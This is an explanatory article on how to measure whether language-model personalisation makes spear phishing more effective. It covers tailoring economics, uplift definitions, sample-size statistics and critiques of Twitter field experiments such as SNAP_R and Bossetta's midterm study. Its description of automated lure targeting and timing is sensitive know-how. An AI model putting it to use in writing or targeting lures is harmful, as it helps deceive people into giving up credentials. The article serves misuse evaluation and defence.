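# Measuring whether AI personalisation makes spear phishing more effective: experiments on live social platforms and their limits

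## What spear phishing is and why its AI uplift is hard to know

Phishing is deceiving someone by message into an unsafe act, such as opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Security researchers call the message a lure, and it can arrive by email, by text or through a social platform. Most phishing is generic, meaning the sender sends the same message to thousands of people and counts on a few of them to respond. In spear phishing, the sender personalises the message with facts about the recipient, such as a name, an employer or a known interest, and often poses as a friend or colleague.

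For most of the history of phishing, only a person could tailor a lure to its target. By 2016 researchers had built systems that did this automatically, and a few have since tested such systems on real Twitter users, sending harmless lures without warning and counting who clicked. They wanted to know whether machine-personalised lures catch more people than the lures attackers could send anyway. Good evidence on this is scarce, partly because researchers would have to compare the results with a world without AI, which nobody can observe any more.

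### Tailoring by hand against reaching many

Attackers have long had to choose between effectiveness and scale, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues explained in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A good spear-phishing message takes skilled labour because the attacker has to choose a worthwhile target, research that person's social and professional circle, and write something plausible in that context. Generic phishing needs none of this work, and it is profitable despite very low success rates because extra messages cost almost nothing to send.

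Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attack requiring effort for each victim reaches orders of magnitude fewer people than one whose cost barely depends on the number of recipients. An attacker who works by hand can make up for that only by targeting the few people worth much more than average. So most people never face most attacks, even if they neglect basic precautions. Herley similarly argues in *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* that criminals who want money must expect a profit, and that many technically possible attacks don't offer one.

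The condition fits on one line. Let *g* be the chance that a generic message succeeds with a given person, *t* the chance for a tailored one, *v* the attacker's average gain from a success and *c* the extra cost of tailoring. Tailoring pays when

(*t* − *g*) × *v* > *c*

Suppose tailoring raises the success rate from 4% to 10%. If tailoring each message takes $6 worth of someone's time, it is worth doing only if a success brings in more than $100. If it costs three cents per message, the threshold drops to fifty cents.

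Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, put the cost of personalising one email with a language model (an AI system that generates text) at about three cents. This excludes an attacker's other costs. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) gives a broader estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable once attackers have recovered the cost of building the system. This estimate comes from an economic analysis, so it should carry less weight than a measured cost.

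If personalisation takes this little effort, the trade-off between reach and success may disappear. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), Seymour and Tully explicitly aimed to combine the reach of the "shotgun approach" with the success of spear phishing. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make the trade-off "less acute" and to let in new attackers, since someone with such a tool might not even need to speak the target's language.

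AI could increase the harm from spear phishing in two separate ways. It could make each lure more convincing. It could also produce lures that are no better than a competent person's, perhaps somewhat worse, but so cheaply that attackers start sending tailored messages to people they would not have bothered with before. Clicks per message measure only the first effect.

Czybik and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. These figures are consistent with spear phishing being rare and potent, but they are poor evidence of how much the tailoring itself contributes, because attackers who tailor their emails also choose their victims carefully.

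### Why social platforms suit phishing

Tailoring a message requires facts about its target, and people publish many facts about themselves on social platforms. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes emails that a language model wrote using public social media data. Volunteers found them less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

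Phishers can also send the lure through a social platform. *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (Bossetta, 2018) describes features of Twitter (now X) that helped phishers at the time. Profiles were public by default, and a stranger could write to a user, which triggered a notification. Shortened links, which hide their destination, were common because posts had a tight length limit, and people who came for news were used to clicking links. Twitter also allowed software to run accounts, so one person could contact many others.

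An attacker who takes over one social media account can use it to target the owner's contacts, and research cited by Bossetta found that people opened links from their own connections more readily than links from strangers. But Bossetta thought that probably only a small portion of phishing by state-sponsored groups ran through social media. Email was the usual route, and click rates measured on Twitter may not carry over to it.

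The first automated systems benefited from readers' low expectations. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) noted that social media users readily accept broken English and that short posts leave less room for grammatical errors. They contrasted this with an earlier attempt to generate whole emails, which were sent to phishers. The English was noticeably unlike a person's, and the 41 emails drew 2 responses.

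Those early text generators were crude by today's standards. Some were Markov models, which choose each word based only on the one before it and often produce nonsense. Others were small neural networks that could keep track of words from earlier in the sentence. Language models have since replaced them and write fluent, coherent text at length, so a click rate from 2016 or 2018 is weak evidence of how well a current system's lures would work.

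### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the best alternative available without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the conflicting ways the term is used. RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute meant the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. Uplift can therefore be large in one sense and small in another.

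In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use a concept close to uplift called marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. They studied AI models that anyone can download, and checked whether each of seven published analyses of misuse had established any marginal risk. The one on spear phishing, a 2023 paper by Hazell, had not, though they noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. Showing that a model can write a plausible lure does not establish whether an attacker does any better with it, especially since email filters catch phishing messages written by both people and models.

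In an invented example of a better test, a researcher picks 300 users of a platform, randomly divides them into three groups, or arms, of 100, and sends each user one harmless lure. This is a field experiment because the users are in their ordinary setting and, in this case, do not know about the study. One arm gets a generic message, another gets messages tailored by a person, and the third gets messages tailored by a language model. Four people click in the generic arm, 11 in the hand-tailored arm and 12 in the AI arm.

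The click rate is clicks divided by messages sent, which here is 4% for the generic message, 11% for the human-written one and 12% for the AI-written one. AI seems to have tripled the click rate compared with the generic message, but it added only one percentage point compared with the human writer, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The uplift depends on what the attacker could have sent without AI. Someone who could only have sent generic messages gains eight percentage points. Someone with the skill and patience to tailor messages by hand gains almost nothing in clicks, though the hours saved may be worth a lot.

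If the platform's filters had blocked 20 of the 100 AI messages, the 12 clicks would have come from the 80 people who received one, a rate of 15%. The 12% rate describes what an attacker would get from that platform with its defences running, while the 15% rate is closer to a measure of how well the lures worked on the people they reached. Comparing a "sent" rate from one study with a "delivered" rate from another can therefore show a difference where there is none.

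### Why totals of losses cannot show uplift

Police forces and security companies already count phishing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity) for 2025, with losses of $215.8 million. It also lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million.

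The AI losses are about four times the phishing losses, which is possible because the AI label covers every type of crime. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI total came from investment scams, which leaves roughly $261 million for everything else. The phishing total also excludes business email compromise, which the FBI counts separately, with losses of $3 billion, although it too works by deceiving people through messages. iTnews notes that the FBI thinks the AI figures could be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written message contains few signs of it.

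Better labels would not be enough to measure uplift, however, even if records showed the true origin of every phishing message sent in 2025 and the money it brought in. Uplift is the difference between that total and what the same criminals would have made in 2025 without AI, and no record contains the second number. If every phisher had switched to language models and caught exactly the people they would have caught anyway, all the losses would be labelled as AI and the uplift would be zero. Losses can also understate uplift, since they could stay flat in a year when AI helped attackers a great deal if filters improved at the same pace.

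Trends in phishing detections also cannot show how much AI contributed. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reported that phishing detections by the security company Proofpoint had grown 4.5-fold in a year across Europe and 1.5-fold worldwide. AI could explain the gap, since language models let attackers write convincingly in languages they do not speak, but so could a few very large campaigns, or a change in Proofpoint's customers or in what its filters catch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against the same inference inside organisations, where performance can improve while people are using AI without AI being the cause. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who receives which message, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

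### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments on live platforms come closest to real attacks because the recipients are ordinary users who suspect nothing. Bossetta, for instance, did not notify users before running what he called a live field experiment. Such experiments are few and small, and the platform may intervene before they finish.

Universities and companies can run larger trials on their own members or staff. Czybik and colleagues emailed about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training, working closely with its data protection office and security team. Recipients in such trials still do not know that a particular message is a test, but they all belong to one institution, the messages arrive by email, and the institution has a say in what the researchers may send.

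Other studies use volunteers, who either receive lures after agreeing to take part in research or rate messages on a screen. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,436 evaluations of simulated phishing emails from working adults, including whether they would click. This method harms nobody and lets researchers vary the amount of personalisation step by step. But what people say they would do in a survey, after being told what it is about, may differ from what they do on a busy morning.

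The remaining evidence comes from observing real attacks and the phishing exercises that companies run to train employees. These datasets can be enormous, but usually nobody has assigned the messages at random, so comparisons between AI and human lures are unreliable. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, covered an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and its case for recording leaked passwords and reports of suspicious messages as well as clicks. Clicks are also an incomplete measure in the platform experiments, because researchers generally see nothing after the click, and some people who open a link close the page without giving anything away.

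## What an experiment must compare, and how many people it needs

Either a person or a language model can write a lure, and either can make it generic or personalised. An experiment that tests all four combinations has a two-by-two design. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,200 users of a platform into four arms of 300 and sends each user one harmless lure. These invented results show clicks divided by messages sent:

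| | Generic message | Personalised message |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 12 of 300 (4%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| Written by AI | 15 of 300 (5%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

Each row shows the effect of personalisation, which adds eight percentage points when a person writes the message and five when AI does. The right-hand column compares personalised messages, where AI falls two points short of a person. The left-hand column compares generic messages, where AI does one point better, perhaps because it writes more fluently.

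A researcher who compared only the AI-personalised message with the human-written generic one would see 10% against 4%, but could not tell how much of the gap came from the personalisation and how much from the AI's writing. Czybik and colleagues sent all four kinds of message in their university trial and knew of no earlier study that had done so.

The results of the human-written arms also depend on who writes the messages. A security researcher who spends an hour on each message is much harder for AI to beat than a novice who spends two minutes, and if one person writes every message, the results reflect that person's skill. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. Some of these trials gave the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it access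 to human experts. The interviewees warned that readers can misinterpret an uplift figure if the researchers do not state what they compared AI with.

### Why chance should decide who gets which message

Random assignment gives each arm roughly equal shares of wary and careless people, and it also tends to balance traits that nobody measured. The researcher has to keep everything else the same, including the sender, the time of day and the kind of request. If the AI message invites people to a survey and the human one asks them to reset a password, any difference in response may be due to the request rather than to who wrote the message.

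A researcher can tailor messages only to people who have published something about themselves, and such people may be more or less likely than others to click on any message. Participants in all four arms should therefore come from the same pool of people with public information, even though two of the arms do not use it.

A platform's filters can undo the randomisation if they block more messages in one arm than in another, since the people who still receive a message are no longer a random sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. In a click experiment, this means dividing clicks by messages sent and reporting the rate for delivered messages as a secondary result. The guidelines also warn about spillover between arms. On a social platform, for example, a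 user who spots a lure may warn friends in a different arm. Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising whole groups of connected people, but they then need a larger sample.

Without a comparison arm, a click rate measures vulnerability, or how readily certain people fall for a certain message. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites a study in which AI-generated phishing emails deceived 11% of senior volunteers. That figure is useful for protecting older people, but it isn't evidence that AI makes phishing more effective, because a human fraudster's emails might have deceived just as many.

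Borrowing a comparison arm from another study does not solve the problem, because click rates vary so much between groups of people. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* is the phishing-training company Pistachio's own report on the 2.47 million simulated attacks that Townsend covered. It reports that departments sent a near-identical mix of easy and hard tests had cumulative click rates ranging from 26% to 41%. That 15-point gap is larger than any difference in the invented table, and it arose without any change in who or what wrote the lures.

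### Differences, ratios and their margins of error

Researchers can compare two click rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, by taking their difference or their ratio. In the table, the click rate for the AI-personalised message is six percentage points higher than for the human-written generic one, or 2.5 times as high.

Ratios are easier to compare across groups with different starting click rates, but they can make a tiny effect look large. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 10% to 30% are both a tripling, but for every 500 messages the first gives an attacker one more click and the second gives 100 more. Whether tailoring is worth the effort depends on the difference, so researchers should report it along with the ratio.

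Chance affects both numbers. For arms of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. (The formula becomes unreliable when an arm has only a handful of clicks, and statisticians then use exact methods.) Putting in 10%, 4% and 300 people per arm gives

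0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.09/300 + 0.0384/300) = 0.06 ± 0.041

The interval runs from 1.9 to 10.1 percentage points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true effect could be small or very large. The interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 4.8, so reporting only that AI makes phishing "2.5 times as effective" would imply far more precision than the data allow.

Hand-tailored messages did two points better than AI-tailored ones, with an interval from seven points worse for AI to three points better. This result does not show that AI matches a person. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend an equivalence test for such cases. The researcher decides beforehand how small a gap counts as negligible, then tests whether the true gap is smaller than that. If the true rate is 10% for both kinds of message and a gap of three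 points counts as negligible, the test needs about 1,700 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

The two-by-two design needs fewer people to test whether personalisation works in general, because the researcher can combine the rows. Of the 600 people sent personalised messages, 66 clicked (11%), compared with 27 of the 600 sent generic ones (4.5%). The difference is 6.5 percentage points, plus or minus 3.0.

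It is harder to establish whether personalisation helps AI less than it helps a person. The gain was five points for AI and eight for a person, but the margin of error on that three-point difference is 6.0 points, twice the difference itself. Halving a margin takes four times as many people, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises roughly quadrupling the sample for questions of this kind.

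### How many people each arm needs

Before the experiment, a researcher has to choose how often to risk two kinds of mistake. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 5% is conventional. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is conventional. For equal arms, the standard formula for the number of people in each is then

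*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Stricter standards mean larger numbers there and more people:

| True click rates | 5% significance, 80% power | 5% significance, 95% power | 0.5% significance, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 4% | 280 per arm | 460 per arm | 470 per arm |
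| 10% and 7% | 1,350 per arm | 2,240 per arm | 2,290 per arm |

Halving the gap from six points to three means the experiment needs almost five times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. This is a problem for research on AI uplift, because the gap that matters most for a skilled attacker, between an AI and a competent person, is likely to be small. The gap between personalised and generic messages may well be large.

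Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects. If an experiment has 69 people per arm and 20% click on the weaker message, the stronger message needs a true click rate of about 41% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no significant difference in an experiment of this size therefore rules out very little.

Significant results from small experiments can also exaggerate the effect. If 20% of people click in one arm of 69, about 35% must click in the other for the difference to be significant. So if the true rate in the second arm were 28%, the experiment could find a significant result only if chance nearly doubled the difference, from 8 percentage points to about 15. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is a good reason to distrust a dramatic finding from a small sample until someone replicates it.

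The stricter columns reflect a disagreement about whether false positives or missed effects are worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI, because false findings in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% level but want at least 95% power, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their argument is strongest for weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and phishing is a less extreme case. Meeting both standards would take about 710 people per arm to tell 10% from 4%. The full two-by-two design would need over 2,800 people, and an experiment on a live platform would deceive them without their consent.

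### Clicks per message and clicks per hour

AI can be worse than a person at writing lures and still be more useful to an attacker. In the invented table, the click rate for personalised messages is 12% when a person writes them and 10% when AI does. If the person writes ten messages an hour and someone supervising the AI system can send 200, the person would get 1.2 clicks an hour and the AI system would get 20.

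The cost per click differs almost as much. If an hour of labour costs $30 and each AI message adds three cents, a click costs $25 by hand and $1.80 with AI. An attacker might first have to spend 40 hours building the system, and could have got 48 clicks by hand in that time. The system would make up for those clicks in under three hours.

Czybik and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trial. Hand-written spear phishing got more clicks per message, but each email took about seven minutes to write, while generating one with AI took about 45 seconds of computing.

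The right measure depends on how many targets the attacker has. Someone who wants to get into one company with 50 employees can expect six clicks from hand-tailored messages and five from AI-tailored ones, and may be willing to put in the extra hours. Someone with a list of 10,000 people would need 1,000 hours to write to them all by hand. For that attacker, the realistic alternative to AI is a generic message, which can also reach the whole list with little work, so the relevant measure is again clicks per message. The attacker could expect 1,000 clicks with AI tailoring and 400 without it.

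Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a related distinction in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. They suggest measuring how much AI reduces the cost of each stage of an attack, using completion times, success rates and how easily the system can repeat a task against many targets. A click experiment can provide most of these measurements if the researcher also logs the time and money spent on each arm, including the time people spent checking the AI's work.

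### From a click to a loss

In most phishing attacks, a click does no harm by itself. A loss requires the message to get past the filters, the recipient to see it, click, and enter a password or other credentials, and the attacker to turn those into money or access. The chance of a loss is the product of the chances at each step, so the effect of AI on losses is the product of its effects at each step.

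Suppose that 4% of the people who receive a generic message click, and half of those who click enter their password. A personalised AI message triples the click rate to 12%, but many of the additional people are merely curious, and only a fifth of those who click enter a password. The share of recipients who give away a password then rises from 2% to 2.4%, a factor of 1.2. If filters also stop a fifth of the AI messages and none of the generic ones, the AI messages get passwords from about 1.9% of the people targeted, slightly fewer than the generic ones. Click rates could also understate the effect of personalisation, since a convincing message might make people trust the page behind the link.

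Most people who click a phishing link do not go on to submit a password. Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* covers exercises that companies ran on their own employees. In these, 5.42% of recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, or about 37% of those who clicked.

The proportion of clicks that lead to credential leaks can also change. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Pistachio's data on clients six and twelve months into its training programme. Clicks were 27% lower at twelve months and credential leaks were 41% lower, so leaks per click had fallen by about a fifth. Measuring only clicks would have underestimated the improvement.

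These percentages come from a subset of 648 organisations, and the groups at the two stages overlapped but were not identical, so some of the change may reflect different people. Pistachio also has a commercial interest in showing progress. Since the data do not separate AI lures from human ones, they are evidence only that clicks and leaks can change at different rates.

Measuring a step after the click, such as entering a password, would bring an experiment closer to actual harm, but fewer people reach later steps, so the experiment needs more participants. If 37% of clickers enter a password in every arm, click rates of 10% and 4% become password rates of 3.7% and 1.5%. Detecting that difference takes about 820 people per arm, compared with 280 for clicks.

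It also matters whether the step that AI improves was holding attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues look for such bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. A gang that already collects more passwords than it can use gains little from additional clicks.

### How a click experiment fits published definitions of misuse uplift

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test whether AI could help someone build weapons or hack computers: automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts probe a model for harmful abilities), and human uplift trials. A click experiment is closest to a human uplift trial. The difference is that an uplift trial randomly assigns people standing in for attackers to work with or without AI, while a click experiment randomly assigns the targets to receive different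 lures.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical uplift trial, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, AI made novices 2.2 times as fast and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 157 people split by both skill and access to AI. The trial did not test phishing, but measuring success and speed separately would also suit a click experiment.

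Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced AI model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

*U* = performance of a person with AI / performance of a person without AI

With the invented figures for personalised messages, the ratio is 0.83 if performance is measured in clicks per message and about 17 if it is measured in clicks per hour. Both fit the definition, so a published value of *U* for phishing means little unless the reader knows which measure of performance it uses.

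They also want every study to include at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The two-by-two design covers the first two but has no arm in which a person edits the AI's draft, as plenty of attackers presumably would. A fifth arm could test this.

Two other parts of their framework fit phishing less well. If people without AI score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has created a new ability. In a click experiment, a zero may be due to chance. With a true click rate of 4%, an arm of 50 people has a 13% chance of producing no clicks. They also give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but a much smaller increase could do a lot of damage when a crime reaches millions of people.

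AI companies have mostly run uplift trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants, which found at most a mild uplift that was not significant. It also lists later uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they use safe tasks instead, and success on those may not predict success at building one. Phishing is easier to test realistically, because clicking on a harmless link is very close to clicking on a harmful one.

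The UK AI Security Institute tested whether language models help with fraud by judging their output without sending it to anyone. It ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models, scoring whether the output was directly usable in a fraud attempt and whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the risk was about the same as from a basic internet search. The tests excluded agentic tools, which carry out tasks by themselves and are the AI systems most likely to increase the number of messages an attacker can send. A search engine is also a weak comparison for spear phishing, because an attacker without AI would write the message by hand.

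Researchers could combine an uplift trial with a click experiment. They would randomly give some novices access to AI, ask all the novices to write lures, and randomly assign those lures to recipients. This would measure how much AI helps a typical unskilled attacker get targets to click. But the experiment would need many writers as well as many recipients, since 2,000 recipients cannot make up for having only five writers in each group.

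## Experiments on real users of Twitter and Facebook

In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, built a tool called SNAP_R and tested it on Twitter users without their knowledge. The tool picked users it predicted were likely to click or would be valuable to an attacker. An early text generator wrote each of them a short post on a topic they often posted about. The posts came from an account the researchers had made to look like an ordinary user's.

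In the pilot, Seymour and Tully sent 90 posts to people using a common hashtag. Every link led to Google's home page, so clicking was harmless. In their conference slides, they gave the click rate as a share of posts sent: 17% after two hours and "between 30% and 66%" after two days.

### Why the range is so wide

The range is not a margin of error. It comes from two ways of deciding which visits to a link were clicks by people.

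Each recipient got a separate shortened link, and the shortening service logged the visits. After two days it had logged visits to all 90 links, but the click rate among people may have been below 100% because programs also open links. Social media sites, for example, crawl the links that users post to check them against lists of harmful pages, as Seymour and Tully explained in their 2018 paper.

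For 27 of the 90 posts (30%), the log recorded Twitter's own link service as the referrer, the site the visitor came from. The two researchers took these visits to be people clicking in Twitter's web application. They inferred the remaining clicks, on about 32 posts (36%), from location, because the visits came from countries where they thought crawlers were unlikely to operate.

Neither test is certain. Someone who opened the link outside the web application might not have left that referrer, so 30% could be too low. Location is weaker evidence because it shows where a visit came from, not whether a person made it. Some clicks were certainly human. The link led to Google's home page, and according to ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a few recipients replied that the link was broken and asked for it again.

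With only 90 recipients, the margin of sampling error is about 9 points for the lower figure and 10 for the upper one. The uncertainty about what counted as a click is much larger.

Journalists reported different ends of the range. Engadget's *Researcher-created Twitter bot phishes two out of three users* (2016) used the top figure in its headline, while Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise* gave 30% to 35%. The lower figure is safer to quote because the evidence for those clicks is more direct.

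The pilot had no comparison arm, so Seymour and Tully compared their result with rates from other studies, which were 5% to 14% for large phishing campaigns and 45% for manual spear phishing. In the 2018 paper, they wrote that SNAP_R had tripled the success rates of historic email campaigns.

But the older rates do not all measure clicks. Seymour and Tully described the figure near the top of the 5% to 14% range, which came from Google, as the share of users who entered their credentials on a phishing site, a step after the click. The older campaigns also ran by email, whereas SNAP_R tweeted at users it rated likely to click, at times when they were likely to be online. Seymour and Tully found that the click rate fell drastically without this scheduling. Much of SNAP_R's advantage may therefore come from timing rather than from how well it tailored its messages.

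### A contest with one person

In a second test, SNAP_R competed with a person for two hours, this time without scheduling. The two published accounts agree on the clicks but not on how many people the human contestant wrote to:

| | Person, 2018 paper | Person, 2016 slides | SNAP_R, both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts sent | 129 | about 200 | 819 |
| Clicks, at most | 49 | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks divided by posts sent, at most | 38% | about 25% | 34% |
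| Clicks per hour, at most | 25 | 25 | 138 |

The person did about 4 percentage points better per post than SNAP_R in the 2018 figures, but the margin of error was 9 points, so the test could not show which was better. SNAP_R did 9 points better in the 2016 figures, with a margin of about 7, which would be statistically significant. A misprint is unlikely, because each account also gives a posting rate per minute that matches its own total. The 2018 number probably deserves more weight because it is exact and more recent, but neither account explains the change.

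Either way, SNAP_R had the advantage in volume, sending four to six times as many posts as the human and getting up to 5.6 times as many clicks. In the 2018 abstract, Seymour and Tully wrote that their model could "outperform humans manually performing the same task". The model did get more clicks than one human in two hours, but by the same paper's figures it did not get more clicks per post.

Producing messages at this volume was also cheap. According to the slides, training SNAP_R's neural network took five and a half days on a rented computer costing 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total.

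The human contestant used pre-written messages aimed at a group of users, which is not really spear phishing, and according to the slides copied and pasted them to different hashtags. The contest therefore compared machine-personalised posts with nearly generic human-written ones, so it can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of who wrote the messages. Nobody randomly assigned recipients to the two sides either. If anything, the 2018 figures weaken the case that personalisation helped, since the copied messages did about as well per post.

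### How false clicks distort a comparison

The click counts for both sides of the contest are upper limits, since some of the visits may have come from programs such as crawlers. Even if crawlers inflated both counts equally, they would make lures that differ in effectiveness look more alike.

Suppose people click on a share *h* of the messages in an arm. Among the remaining links, programs open a share *b* in a way that the researcher mistakes for a person. The measured click rate is then

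*h* + *b*(1 − *h*)

If *b* is the same in two arms, the measured difference between them is

(1 − *b*)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

If the true click rates were 10% and 4% and *b* were 30%, the researcher would measure 37% and about 33%. The measured ratio would be 1.1 instead of the true 2.5, and a small experiment would probably find no significant difference.

These invented results are close to the contest's real click rates of 38% for the person and 34% for SNAP_R. If *b* had been 30% in the contest, the true rates would have been about 11% for the person and 5% for SNAP_R. Nobody knows what *b* was, but 30% is plausible, because 36 points of the upper click rate in the pilot depended on an inference from location. The similar click rates in the contest are therefore poor evidence that the tool's posts were as persuasive as the person's.

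Programs can also open more links in one arm than in the other, for instance if a platform checks new links more often than repeated ones. This error could favour either arm. To estimate *b*, researchers could send some of the same lures to accounts that they control and that nobody reads, so every visit would be false. They could also count an action that crawlers rarely take, such as filling in a form, though they would then have fewer events to analyse.

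A related problem is that some recipients may be bots. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* criticised an experiment that used AI-written comments to try to change Reddit users' minds, because it had no controls for bots. The researchers may partly have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. A phishing experiment on a platform with many automated accounts would have the same weakness.

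### Bossetta's test before the 2018 midterms

Before the 2018 midterm elections, Michael Bossetta, a political communication researcher at the University of Copenhagen, adapted SNAP_R to test how readily politically active Americans would click on a stranger's link. He chose ordinary users whose posts showed a clear preference for one party. A Markov model recombined words from each person's recent posts, and an account posing as a news outlet sent them the resulting text with a link to a supposed breaking story. The link led to a short survey.

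Bossetta ran the test in two parts. In the first, about two weeks before the vote, 39 users received a post and 9 clicked (23%). In the second, a week later, 18 of 98 clicked (18%) before Twitter restricted the account. He reported 27 clicks from 138 users in total, or just under 20%. The 95% interval is

0.196 ± 1.96 × √(0.196 × 0.804/138) = 0.196 ± 0.066

so it runs from 13% to 26%. Bossetta's summary that one in five political Twitter users is susceptible could really be one in eight or one in four, even if the users he selected were typical.

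Bossetta also tested whether party, device or closeness to the election affected clicking, and none made a significant difference:

| Group | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing users | 16 of 77 | 21% |
| Left-wing users | 11 of 61 | 18% |
| Desktop users | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Mobile users | 16 of 90 | 18% |

The sample is too small to support his conclusion that political users are "equally susceptible" whatever their party or device. The gap between the parties is 3 points with a margin of error of 13, so right-wing users could be much more likely to click than left-wing users, or noticeably less likely. Twice as many right-wing as left-wing users clicked in the first part of the study, but left-wing users had a slightly higher click rate in the second.

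Bossetta's click data are easier to trust than SNAP_R's. He took them from Twitter's own activity statistics, which showed no click for about four-fifths of the recipients, so Twitter was evidently not counting the kind of crawlers that visited every link in the 2016 pilot. Eight visitors also filled in the survey, which is good evidence that at least those eight were human. Finally, he ran the recipients' accounts through a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, and nearly all scored low.

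Seven users (5%) opened the sender's profile, which showed a news outlet whose only follower was Bossetta. He read the low number as a failure to check sources. That may be too harsh on people who ignored the post, since they had no reason to look up who sent it. A count of how many of the 27 clickers checked the profile first would be more useful, but he describes only one clicker who viewed it, and that person did so three times.

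That user replied angrily, with profanity and a racial slur, calling the account fake and linking it to the Democratic Party. The text generator had recombined the user's own words so that an insult once aimed at someone else now seemed to apply to President Trump. The effectiveness of personalised lures like this one is hard to measure because every recipient gets a different text. Some texts were presumably plausible, while others were baffling or insulting. The click rate is an average over all of them, and a better generator could change it a good deal.

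Some of the counts do not add up. The two parts had 39 and 98 recipients, which makes 137 in total, not 138. The party totals match if all 40 people selected for the first part are included, so the 138 seems to include one user with a private account who never received a post. Bossetta gives the number selected for the second part as 198 in one place and 196 in another. His timing test includes 81 non-clickers in the second part instead of 80, and his device test includes 48 desktop users, although his descriptions of the two parts give 50. These discrepancies matter little to the result, since 27 of 137 is also just under 20%.

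### Neither test measured what personalisation adds

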